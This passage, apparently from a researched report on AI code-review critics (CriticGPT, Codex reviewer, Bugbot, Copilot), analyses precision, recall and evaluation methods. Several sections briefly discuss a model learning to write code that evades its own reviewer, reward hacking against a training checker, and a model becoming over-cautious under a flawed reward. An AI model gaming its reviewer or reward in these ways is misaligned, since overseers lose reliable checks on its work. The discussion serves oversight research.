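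On detected bugs, higher settings made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive but added hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Contractors who edited its critiques achieved better trade-offs between comprehensiveness and false alarms than CriticGPT did at any setting.

The same search never made ChatGPT as precise as CriticGPT. One reason may be that ChatGPT rarely writes short, precise critiques for the reward model to select. In the table, even ChatGPT's shortest setting averaged as many comments as CriticGPT's default setting, the 50th percentile.

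This curve describes only code with a known bug. The search forces every candidate critique to begin with a quotation, so even the shortest one comments on something. On a flawless answer, that comment would be a nitpick or a false alarm unless the critic used it to say the code was fine. Many of the ChatGPT answers that contractors rate have no severe problem, so the curve probably understates how often a critic used this way would waste their time.

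McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve is best for RLHF. A missed bug may lead to a good rating for a bad answer, while a hallucinated bug may do the reverse, and it is hard to predict which would do more harm to the model trained on those ratings. Ideally, they would collect separate ratings for each point on the curve and run RLHF on each set, but they considered this prohibitively expensive. The default of about four comments is therefore a reasonable middle setting that hasn't been shown to be optimal.

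### When a comment is worth posting

Maja Trębacz, who proposed FSBS, later worked on the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and its readers are developers who can simply turn it off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the aim as making the following quantity as large as possible:

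```
value = p · S − V − (1 − p) · F
```

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Someone has to verify the comment whether or not it is correct, so *V* isn't multiplied by a probability. Posting nothing has a value of zero, so a comment is worth posting when:

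```
p > (V + F) / (S + F)
```

Suppose that verifying a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage, for example because the developer "fixes" working code. With these invented costs, the threshold depends on the problem:

| Problem | Time saved if the comment is correct | Post if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The change deletes customer data | 600 minutes | 5% |
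| The average leaves out free items | 60 minutes | 38% |
| An error message is confusing | 15 minutes | 86% |
| A code comment has a typo | 2 minutes | never |

The last threshold would be 136%, which is impossible. A comment that saves less time than it takes to verify isn't worth posting, even if it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about style, giving the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

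Under the formula, more comments are worth posting if they take less time to verify. If the critic supplies a failing test that cuts verification to 2 minutes, the threshold for the free-items bug drops from 38% to 28%. If developers are already tired of false alarms and each new one does 40 minutes' worth of damage, the threshold rises to 50%. SWE-check's reward doesn't adjust in this way, because it gives the same credit for every known bug in a diff, whether the bug deletes data or garbles a message.

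All of these quantities are hard to estimate. The time saved depends on whether a test or another reviewer would have caught the bug anyway, and the critic's confidence may not match how often it is right. Trębacz and colleagues publish no values for the costs and call their own balance an "opinionated guess". They don't say that the reviewer calculates the formula, so it is best read as an explanation of their aim.

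### Why OpenAI put precision first

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in the Codex reviewer to reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because they are too impractical to use, and that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer.

A critic that finds fewer bugs can lead to more fixes if developers read more of its comments. Suppose, with invented figures, that one critic finds 60% of bugs, but its comments are so often wrong that developers read only half of them. At most 30% of bugs get fixed because of it. A critic that comments less and finds 45% of bugs, but has 90% of its comments read, could lead to fixes for up to 41%. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how much attention developers lose to false alarms, but GitHub came to a similar view of its own reviewer, Copilot code review. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*,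 the goal in 2024 was thoroughness, and the company later concluded that developers value "high-signal feedback" that helps them finish a pull request quickly.

OpenAI reverses the priority for the automated checks it uses when training models to write code, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer bugs. It can do this because no developer has to read the checks' output. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't need to guess what the programmer intended. CriticGPT falls somewhere between these checks and a reviewer for developers, because its critiques feed into training but a paid contractor reads them first. A contractor can probably tolerate more false alarms than a busy developer, though a noisy critique still takes time to read and can mislead.

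Putting precision first has a drawback that the formula leaves out. The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. The other 64% get a clean review, though some of them presumably contain bugs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and the danger seems greater when developers have learned to trust the reviewer.

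### Setting the balance with written instructions

The Codex reviewer is adjusted through instructions in plain English rather than a numerical modifier like the one in FSBS. Trębacz and colleagues tested several sets of guidelines, ranging from reporting only critical problems that were certain to break something to reporting everything the model could find. Stricter guidelines moved the model towards higher precision, and looser ones towards higher recall. A team can put its preference in the request or in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents that applies to a whole repository or to one package. For example, a payments team could ask for every suspected bug in the code that moves money and only definite bugs elsewhere.

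This is more convenient than a numerical setting but less exact. The word "critical" may affect a new model differently, so a team would have to measure its effect again after an update.

Changing a critic's instructions trades precision against recall, but a better critic can improve on both. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex, which had repository access and purpose-built supporting software, achieved higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

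### Bugbot's eight passes

Another way to reduce false alarms is to review the same code several times and see which complaints come up again. Cursor launched its Bugbot reviewer with this method in July 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes how it worked:

1. Eight passes looked for bugs in parallel, each with the parts of the diff in a different random order.
2. Bugbot grouped similar reports together.
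3. A vote removed any bug that only one pass had found.
4. Bugbot merged each remaining group into a single description and dropped unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings.
5. A separate validator model looked for false positives.
6. Bugbot removed anything it had already posted in an earlier run.

Kaplan calls the third step majority voting, although two votes out of eight were apparently enough. The number of votes required is another way to set the balance. Suppose that each pass has a 30% chance of finding a certain real bug and a 5% chance of making a certain false claim, and that the passes are independent:

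| Rule for posting | Real bug posted | False claim posted |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass, no vote | 30% | 5% |
| At least 1 of 8 passes | 94% | 34% |
| At least 2 of 8 | 74% | 6% |
| At least 3 of 8 | 45% | 0.6% |
| At least 5 of 8 (a true majority) | 6% | under 0.01% |

Compared with a single pass, the two-vote rule more than doubles the chance of reporting the bug and barely increases the chance of the false claim. Requiring a true majority would discard almost everything, including the real bug.

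Real passes are not independent, because they use the same model. If the model is wrong about how a library works, it may make the same mistake in all eight passes, and the vote will then confirm a false claim. Changing the order of the diff was meant to reduce this risk by prompting different lines of reasoning. The validator offers some further protection, though it may make the same mistake.

In autumn 2025, Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that decides what to investigate and which tools to use. Earlier versions had needed instructions that restrained them, but the agent was too cautious, so Cursor told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and to report a possible bug when in doubt. The right instruction evidently depends on how cautious a system already is, and a warning against false alarms that helps one version can make the next one miss bugs.

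Cursor tracks Bugbot's resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers resolve before merging. A language model decides from the final code which bugs count as resolved. During development, Cursor's staff checked the model's verdicts with the people who had written the code, and found nearly all of them correct. Kaplan reports these figures, from which the last two rows follow:

| | July 2025 | January 2026 |
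|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per run | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Resolution rate | 52% | over 70% |
| Resolved reports per run | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Unresolved reports per run | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |

So Bugbot reported considerably more bugs without giving developers more reports that they didn't act on. That is an improvement if the figures are right, but they come from Cursor itself and are little help in estimating how many bugs Bugbot missed. If it reports an average of 0.7 bugs per run, it could be missing one more or ten more. Cursor also tests Bugbot on BugBench, a private set of diffs with human-labeled bugs that could be used to measure recall, but Kaplan gives no scores from it.

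### Copilot's review tiers

GitHub lets users choose between three levels of review. The figures below are GitHub's own, as reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
| Filter | vote | another AI reviewer checks the findings | another AI reviewer checks and combines the findings |
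| Comments that point to real issues | below 75% | 75% | below 75% |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments per review | just over 1 | just over 1 | about 2 |
| Median time | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Max catches the most bugs, but it is less precise than Balanced and costs almost seven times as much. The comparison is uncertain because the code and developers differed between tests. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

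Balanced does better than Lite on both missed bugs and false alarms, with fewer reviewers. Its filtering method may be part of the reason. Voting discards a real bug that only one reviewer noticed and keeps a mistake that several share, whereas a checking reviewer investigates whether the claim is true. In an example from GitHub, one reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. Another file, outside the change, already handled that case, so Copilot could drop the warning. However, GitHub (2026) also describes Balanced as using a "higher-reasoning model", so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

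GitHub's earlier test of Lite isolates the effect of multiple reviewers somewhat better. In September, GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that several agents would produce each Lite review. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), recall rose by 13.6% over the single-reviewer version, the share of comments that prompted a code change rose by 8%, and the cost fell by 8%. These are relative changes, and an AI model judged which comments had prompted a change. Still, recall and the share of comments that prompted a change both rose, so the new version did more than trade missed bugs for false alarms.

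Combining different models also seems to help. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together on ReviewBench (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark of 219 pull requests from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the pair caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup. These figures don't measure false alarms, so the pair may also have raised more of them.

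ReviewBench has a list of known issues for each pull request, and an AI judge can also credit valid findings that are not on the list. There is no such list in live use, so GitHub estimates recall from how much additional human review a pull request still needs. This method misses any bug that both Copilot and the human reviewers overlook. If the shares in the table come from the same method, they are probably too high, perhaps by a lot for subtle bugs.

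GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced an optional setting called Adaptive, which picks a tier for each pull request according to its complexity and risk. Balanced remains the default. A documentation update may need only Lite, while a change to the code that checks users' identities benefits from Max. The Codex formula follows similar logic, in that a more harmful bug justifies acting on a weaker suspicion. With Adaptive, higher risk instead justifies a more extensive search.

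### Why an unresolved comment is not necessarily a false alarm

Zhao compares Bugbot with its competitors by resolution rate, using pull requests from public repositories and a language model as the judge:

| Reviewer | Resolution rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
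| Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

This table does not measure precision, although Zhao reads it that way, because developers may not act on a correct comment. Suppose a critic correctly flags that the price-averaging function drops free items. The developer may know that the shop never gives anything away, or may plan to fix the problem in a later change. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave most valid bugs unfixed for years, which suggests that developers often leave correct comments unaddressed, at least for bugs already in a codebase.

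The opposite mistake is also possible. If a critic wrongly reports that a function crashes on an empty list, a developer may add an unnecessary check just to move on, and the judge may well count the report as resolved. A coding agent that handles review comments automatically might be even more likely to add the check.

If 80 of 100 comments are correct, the precision is 80%. If developers then act on 64 of the correct comments and 4 of the false ones, the resolution rate is only 68%, and half of the 32 unresolved comments describe real bugs.

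The rate can also depend on who wrote the code. In OpenAI's data, authors change their code in response to 53% of the Codex reviewer's comments on pull requests written by people, but only 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. This could be because the reviewer is less accurate on the agent's code, or because people care less about fixing code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, compared with the 52.7% of comments within OpenAI that lead to a code change. Reacting is voluntary, so the first figure may overstate how much developers like the comments, but some developers probably also appreciate a comment and then decide not to act on it.

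The differences between products in Zhao's table are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The products have different customers working on different code, and a product that comments only on clear-cut, easily fixed bugs will have a higher resolution rate than one that also raises difficult design problems. A company that optimised for this rate alone could improve it by withholding real bugs that developers tend to put off fixing. Cursor partly guards against this by reporting the number of bugs per run alongside the rate.

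It would help to know why a developer ignored a comment. GitHub (2026) now lets users give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. (Resolving a comment closes the discussion, which a developer can do without changing any code, so it isn't the same as resolving a bug in Cursor's sense.) Anthropic goes further when developing its coding agent, Claude Code. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by Anthropic, every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with an explanation. This makes each false alarm more disruptive, since nobody can ignore it. Anthropic's reviewer therefore uses one group of agents to look for bugs and another to vote on each finding, and it posts only findings with enough votes. Unlike Bugbot's original vote, this can keep a bug that only one agent found.

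Cursor has started to use developers' responses to adjust Bugbot for each repository. Zhao writes that Bugbot turns downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules, which are written instructions for later reviews. Downvotes and replies mostly reveal unhelpful comments, while human reviewers' comments reveal bugs that Bugbot missed. Bugbot tests each candidate on new pull requests, adopts it if the evidence supports it, and can disable it later if developers keep responding badly. A reply such as "we never have free items" is more useful than an unresolved comment because it shows that the critic was right about the code but lacked information about the business.

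## Letting the critic read the repository and run code

Much of what a critic needs to know is in the rest of the codebase, though some of it is only in developers' heads. CriticGPT couldn't read the rest of the codebase or run the code. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment.

Most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only a diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review a change, but some bugs can't be seen from the diff alone.

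### A bug outside the diff

Suppose that a developer changes the price-averaging function to return cents instead of dollars (the code is again invented):

```diff
 # pricing.py
 def average_price(prices):
     kept = [p for p in prices if p >= 0]
-    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else 0
+    return round(100 * sum(kept) / len(kept)) if kept else 0
```

The new line does exactly what the developer intended. But a file that isn't in the diff contains this:

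```python
# checkout.py
if average_price(basket) > 50:
    require_signature(order)
```

The shop used to require a signature on delivery if the average price was above $50. Now it requires one above 50 cents, which covers nearly every order.

A critic that sees only the diff can at best warn that other code may still depend on prices in dollars, which would be a false alarm if no other code used the function. A critic with access to the repository can search for `average_price(`, open `checkout.py`, and either point to the broken line or drop the warning, so access can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms. If the critic can also run code, it can put a $2 item in a basket and check whether the checkout requires a signature.

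More context isn't always better, though. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review with repository context, identifies irrelevant retrieved material as a significant cause of incorrect comments. Critics may not need much of the repository either. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents were less likely to detect bugs in larger diffs, but repository size had no significant effect after adjusting for diff size. The paper suggests this is because a review usually depends on local context. In the signature example, one search and one extra file are enough.

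### How the Codex reviewer works

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the diff, traces dependencies through the codebase, and runs code and tests. By default, Codex works in a sandbox without network access. This limits the harm unfamiliar code can do, but it also prevents Codex from testing a change against live external services, such as a payment service.

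OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run the reviewer themselves, describes the reviewer's input and output. The prompt contains the diff, with five lines of context around each change, and an instruction to report only problems that the pull request introduced. For each finding, the reviewer gives a file, a range of lines, a priority and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also gives an overall verdict on whether the change is correct. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer reports only P0 and P1 problems on GitHub, the two most urgent levels.

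Trębacz and colleagues treat reviewing as a separate task within Codex's training, but they don't describe the buggy code or the reward used, so it is unclear whether the reviewer learned from inserted bugs, project history, human ratings or a mixture. In a talk about the project, Trębacz says the training should not depend on whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, because agents write a growing share of it.

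OpenAI takes execution further in Codex Security, a separate agent that looks for vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026), the agent tests suspected problems in a sandbox or, if a team has set up a suitable environment, against the running system. It sometimes produces a working demonstration of the attack.

### The human evaluation

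To evaluate the reviewer, OpenAI ran several setups on recent commits from popular open-source repositories. Experienced software engineers judged whether each comment was correct and how important it was. The team compared the setups on incorrect comments, high-impact comments and the number of comments per pull request:

| Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a default prompt and only the diff | many high-impact comments, but also many false alarms |
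| GPT-5 with the repository and code execution | more critical issues caught and fewer false alarms |
| GPT-5-Codex, trained to review code | further improvement, with comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant |

The middle row shows that access helped even without special training. It doesn't separate the benefit of reading more files from that of running code, because GPT-5 got both abilities at once.

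Interpreting the other two measures requires the number of comments, because a reviewer can raise the average quality of its comments by posting fewer of them, without finding any more bugs. Something like this seems to have happened in the automated code review product that CodeRabbit sells. The company's post *GPT-5 Codex* reports that GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5, with about 35% higher precision per comment. The number of good comments therefore probably stayed about the same or fell slightly (0.68 × 1.35 ≈ 0.92), while the number of bad ones fell a lot.

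On CodeRabbit's 25 difficult pull requests, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% of the checks and GPT-5 passed 60%, a small difference for so few pull requests. CodeRabbit had also recently changed other parts of its product. Still, the figures fit OpenAI's stated decision to accept slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

OpenAI's evaluation has two weaknesses. The engineers judged only the comments that a reviewer made, so their ratings don't cover bugs that every setup missed. They also found correctness hard to judge in code they didn't maintain. Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment on Trębacz's own code and discovering only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. An engineer who had never seen the code might well have marked that comment as incorrect. This problem probably affects reviewers with repository access most, because their best findings can depend on files that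 the engineer hasn't read. If so, the evaluation may understate the benefit of access.

### Context that is missing from the repository

Even a critic that can read every file may lack information about what the developer intended or which outside systems depend on the code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from Codex, where one component sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`. Suppose a developer tidies up the code by renaming it `rawResponseItem/done`. The program still compiles, and the notification's "experimental" label makes the change look harmless. But Codex Cloud listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. If a client like this is in a different repository, the critic can't find it by searching the current one.

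The Codex team added a rule to `AGENTS.md` that tells the reviewer to look for breaking changes to these notifications. In OpenAI's tests of such rules, the reviewer made 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. The tests used known violations of the rules, so they show that the reviewer can apply written local knowledge, but not that it finds more bugs of other kinds. Srikanth also warns that broad rules easily create noise, and recommends a few narrow ones that each state a safe alternative. For the notification, the safe alternative is to keep the old name or add a compatible new event.

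When an AI agent wrote the code, the critic can also be given the record of the agent's work, which can include failed attempts and test results that don't appear in the final diff. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* measured what share of the known findings reviewers recovered with and without this record. Access to the full record raised the average from 23.03% to 25.87%, but helped in only four of six configurations. Four other ways of presenting or using the record worked better, with average gains of 4.05 to 7.32 percentage points over reviewing the diff alone.

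### Why OpenAI uses a different check in training

OpenAI also needs automated checks when it trains Codex to write code, because the results determine the reward. It might seem efficient to use the shipped reviewer for this, but Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single verifier could fail at both jobs. Here are two invented checkers, one sensitive and one strict:

| | Sensitive checker | Strict checker |
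|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs flagged | 90% | 45% |
| Correct programs flagged | 20% | 2% |
| Difference | 70 points | 43 points |
| Share of flags that are right, if 10% of programs are wrong | 33% | 71% |

If programs earn a reward when the checker doesn't flag them, the sensitive checker separates correct programs from wrong ones more clearly than the strict one. Its false alarms deny some correct programs their reward, but if they are random, they largely average out over many programs. A developer, however, deals with one pull request at a time and would find two out of three of the sensitive checker's warnings wrong. The strict checker is much better for the developer, but it would reward more than half of the wrong programs.

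A training checker can also enforce exact requirements, such as "return 0 for an empty list". The description of a real pull request may be vague, and a reviewer that treated its interpretation of the requirements as certain would flag deliberate choices as bugs.

Systematic false alarms in training are more harmful than random ones. If a checker flags every function that doesn't validate its input, the model can increase its reward by adding unnecessary checks everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that over-optimises for such a reward could become too cautious or write in a stylised way that frustrates users.

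Keeping the shipped reviewer out of the reward should have another benefit, although OpenAI doesn't make this argument. A model trained against that reviewer would earn a reward whenever its bugs went unnoticed, which could teach it to write the kinds of bug that the reviewer misses. A separate check reduces this pressure, but doesn't remove it if both checks miss the same kinds of bug.

### How much computing a review needs

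By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, so the amount of computing each review takes matters. Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewing a change can take much less computing than writing it. Writing a correct change often requires a broad search for a solution, while showing that a change is wrong may require only a specific suspicion and a way to check it.

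To test this, they collected comments that an earlier review model had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. They ran GPT-5.1-Codex with different token budgets and measured how many of the bugs it also found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs.

The reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance fell more steeply on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Choi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GPT-5.2 had much more trouble repairing models' own errors than bugs that people had inserted. Reviewing on a small budget therefore seems riskiest for AI-written code, where teams may also be most tempted to do it.

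Because the study counts only bugs that people had already confirmed, it may underestimate the value of a larger budget. Suppose that a set of changes contains 100 serious bugs, 60 of them known:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Unknown bugs found | 8 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Recall as measured | 80% | 85% |
| True recall | 56% | 79% |

In this invented case, the reviewer finds 23 more bugs with the larger budget, even though the increase seems almost useless. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether new findings are correct without more human input. They also report that extra budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration (how well the reviewer's confidence matches its accuracy). That result is harder to assess for the same reason, since a comment that matches no known bug could be a false alarm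 or a discovery.

The known bugs may also be unusually easy for GPT-5.1-Codex to find, because an earlier OpenAI model had already found them. Bugs that both models tend to overlook were not included in the test.

### When one model writes and reviews the code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, reports that the model learns the two skills through different training methods. But it may still make the same mistake in both roles. If the model wrongly believes that a library function returns sorted results, it may write code that relies on this and then approve that code when reviewing it. Trębacz also raises the possibility that the model could learn to write code that evades its own reviewer.

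OpenAI has not measured this risk directly. As a proxy, it compares how often the reviewer raises problems worth acting on in pull requests from Codex and from people. Authors act on 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of those on people's, but Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer "similarly effective" on both and conclude that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened.

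These figures make it unlikely that the reviewer has become useless on Codex's code, but they are weak evidence against a partial loss of independence. The percentages describe only the comments that the reviewer made, not the bugs it missed. Even a count of useful findings per pull request could be misleading, as these invented figures show:

| Author of the code | Bugs per 100 pull requests | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
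|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Codex, reviewer equally good | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Codex, reviewer half as good | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 |

The proxy gives the same result in all three cases, although the reviewer misses three times as many bugs in the last one. The proxy could also wrongly suggest a loss of independence if Codex started to write better code, because the reviewer would then find fewer problems in it.

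A better measure would use bugs that come to light without the reviewer's help. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up work to fix bugs. This evidence is more independent, but the drop could also come from the generator writing better code, and the report doesn't separate Codex's code from people's. Researchers could also insert known bugs into Codex's code, or have another company's model review the same pull requests. In GitHub's test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic together caught more critical bugs than the best single-model setup, which suggests that a second company's model can find some bugs the first one misses. However, GitHub didn't test models on their own code.

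OpenAI has since moved further towards using one model for everything. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Romain Huet, who says the company has had no separate line of coding models since GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* identifies GPT-5.3 as the last standalone Codex model. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5, a general model, for complex coding work, and its guide for teams that run their own reviews recommends the same model. A team that follows both recommendations will have the same model write and review its code.

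The amount of code to review is also growing. Srikanth wrote in July 2026 that the weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter. OpenAI still describes Codex as an additional reviewer, and relies on tests, branch protections and required approvals to block changes that shouldn't be merged.

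## How many bugs trained critics find, on planted and on natural bugs

CriticGPT caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the same code. Its advantage was smaller on detected bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. Most of the published figures are preference rates, which measure how often people preferred one critique to another and only indirectly reflect how many bugs a critic found.

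### Elo scores

McAleese and colleagues summarise these preferences as Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If critic A has the score *R*_A and critic B has *R*_B, the estimated probability that a contractor prefers A's critique is:

```
P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

Suppose that A has a score of 1,100 and B has 1,000. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56. The probability is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. Only the difference between the scores matters:

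| A's lead in Elo points | Contractors prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 240 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models, except that one Bradley–Terry point is about 174 Elo points. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

A preference rate can give a rough idea of the difference in catch rates. Suppose contractors always prefer the critique that catches the known bug when only one of the two does, and otherwise choose at random. Then:

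```
preference rate = 1/2 + (A's catch rate − B's catch rate) / 2
```

If critic A catches 70% of bugs and critic B catches 30%, the formula implies that contractors will prefer A 70% of the time. This is only a guide, because real contractors also care about false claims, style and other bugs.

### Inserted bugs

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart without stating the percentages in the text. They report that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 Elo points. If those preferences depended only on catching the known bug, the models' catch rate would be at least 60 percentage points higher than the contractors'.

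The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. McAleese and colleagues are certain that some people could outperform the models, so the result applies to OpenAI's usual contractors and not to the best available reviewers.

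After reading some of the human critiques, the researchers gave three reasons why people found fewer bugs. The most important was that people made fewer comments. The second was that they lacked some specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The third was that some of the inserted bugs were very hard to spot.

The comparison overstates the models' advantage over the human contractors, because the contractors wrote fewer comments. A contractor who reports one serious problem and stops gets no credit if the inserted bug is a different one, and a model that lists five problems is more likely to include it. Human critiques also had far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than those from either model. The contractors might have caught more bugs if OpenAI had paid them to list every suspicion, though they would probably have raised more false alarms too.

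By contrast, OpenAI's method of collecting bugs made the test harder for the models, because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a critic missed at least once in three attempts. This rule also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT. Contractors checked some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT, and a bug that one critic missed is likely to be hard for that critic in particular. The reported results combine the two groups of bugs.

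### Detected bugs

On detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT to both alternatives by almost the same margin. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| CriticGPT compared with | Preferred | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% | 91 |
| ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% | 90 |

OpenAI rounds both results to 63%, so they are easy to confuse. The 63% in the paper's abstract is from the comparison with people, while the 63% in OpenAI's announcement is from the comparison with ChatGPT.

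A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side of the estimate, so it looks almost twice as precise as the more common 95% interval. The 95% intervals also stay above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

On a consistent Elo scale, the two results would make ChatGPT and the human reviewers about equal on detected bugs. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones. People were probably more competitive on detected bugs because another person had already caught every bug in that set.

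As with inserted bugs, the contractors who compared the critiques saw a description of the known bug. This favours critiques that mention that bug over critiques that find something else. All the code contained a known problem, so the results don't show how CriticGPT compares with people on correct code.

The comparison with ChatGPT also mixes the effect of training with the effect of search. CriticGPT's results were obtained with Force Sampling Beam Search, which picks one critique from 28 candidates, while ChatGPT apparently wrote a single critique in response to a prompt. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected bugs. Some of its 13-point lead over an even split may therefore come from the search, although the search depends on a reward model trained on the same critique data.

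This test leaves out bugs that raters overlooked, but CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of those answers were not about code.

### How OpenAI arrived at the 30-fold estimate

To estimate how much larger a general model would have to be to match a trained critic, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4-style models with different amounts of pre-training compute. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They measured how often each model missed inserted bugs, both after ordinary ChatGPT training and after critique training without search.

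Larger models missed fewer bugs, and critique training helped at every size. Extrapolating from the ordinary models, the researchers estimated that one would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's miss rate.

An invented example shows how such an estimate works and how sensitive it is. Suppose that ChatGPT misses 40% of the bugs and CriticGPT misses 25%, and that each tenfold increase in compute reduces ChatGPT's miss rate by a fixed number of points:

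| Reduction for each tenfold increase | Compute needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 75 times as much |
| 10 points | 32 times as much |
| 12 points | 18 times as much |

A small error in the slope changes the estimate several-fold, so "around 30" is best read as "probably more than a few times". The estimate also assumes that the trend continues beyond the range of the trained models and that nothing else about ChatGPT's training changes. Training methods have changed a great deal since 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a general model would take to catch up.

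The estimate counts only missed bugs, so a critic could score better just by reporting more problems. That doesn't seem to explain CriticGPT's result, since its critiques were more concise than ChatGPT's.

### Critics and the tampering classifiers

McAleese and colleagues also compared the critics with classifiers they trained to spot tampering. To make the classifiers as good at this task as possible, they added a lot of code from other sources to the training data and tuned the mixture.

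Small classifiers had difficulty distinguishing tampered from untampered code, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The classifiers' scores did not predict well which bugs the critics would find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to extract all the information a model has about a piece of code.

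The critic's task is easier in one respect, because a critic can make four comments and succeed if one of them describes the bug, while a classifier has to give a single verdict. The critic might have made just as many complaints about the untampered version, and the 54% doesn't include those. The catch rate in the other 90% of cases would also be useful to know. If it was much higher, the bugs that fooled the classifier were hard for critics too.

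### SWE-check and Claude Opus 4.6

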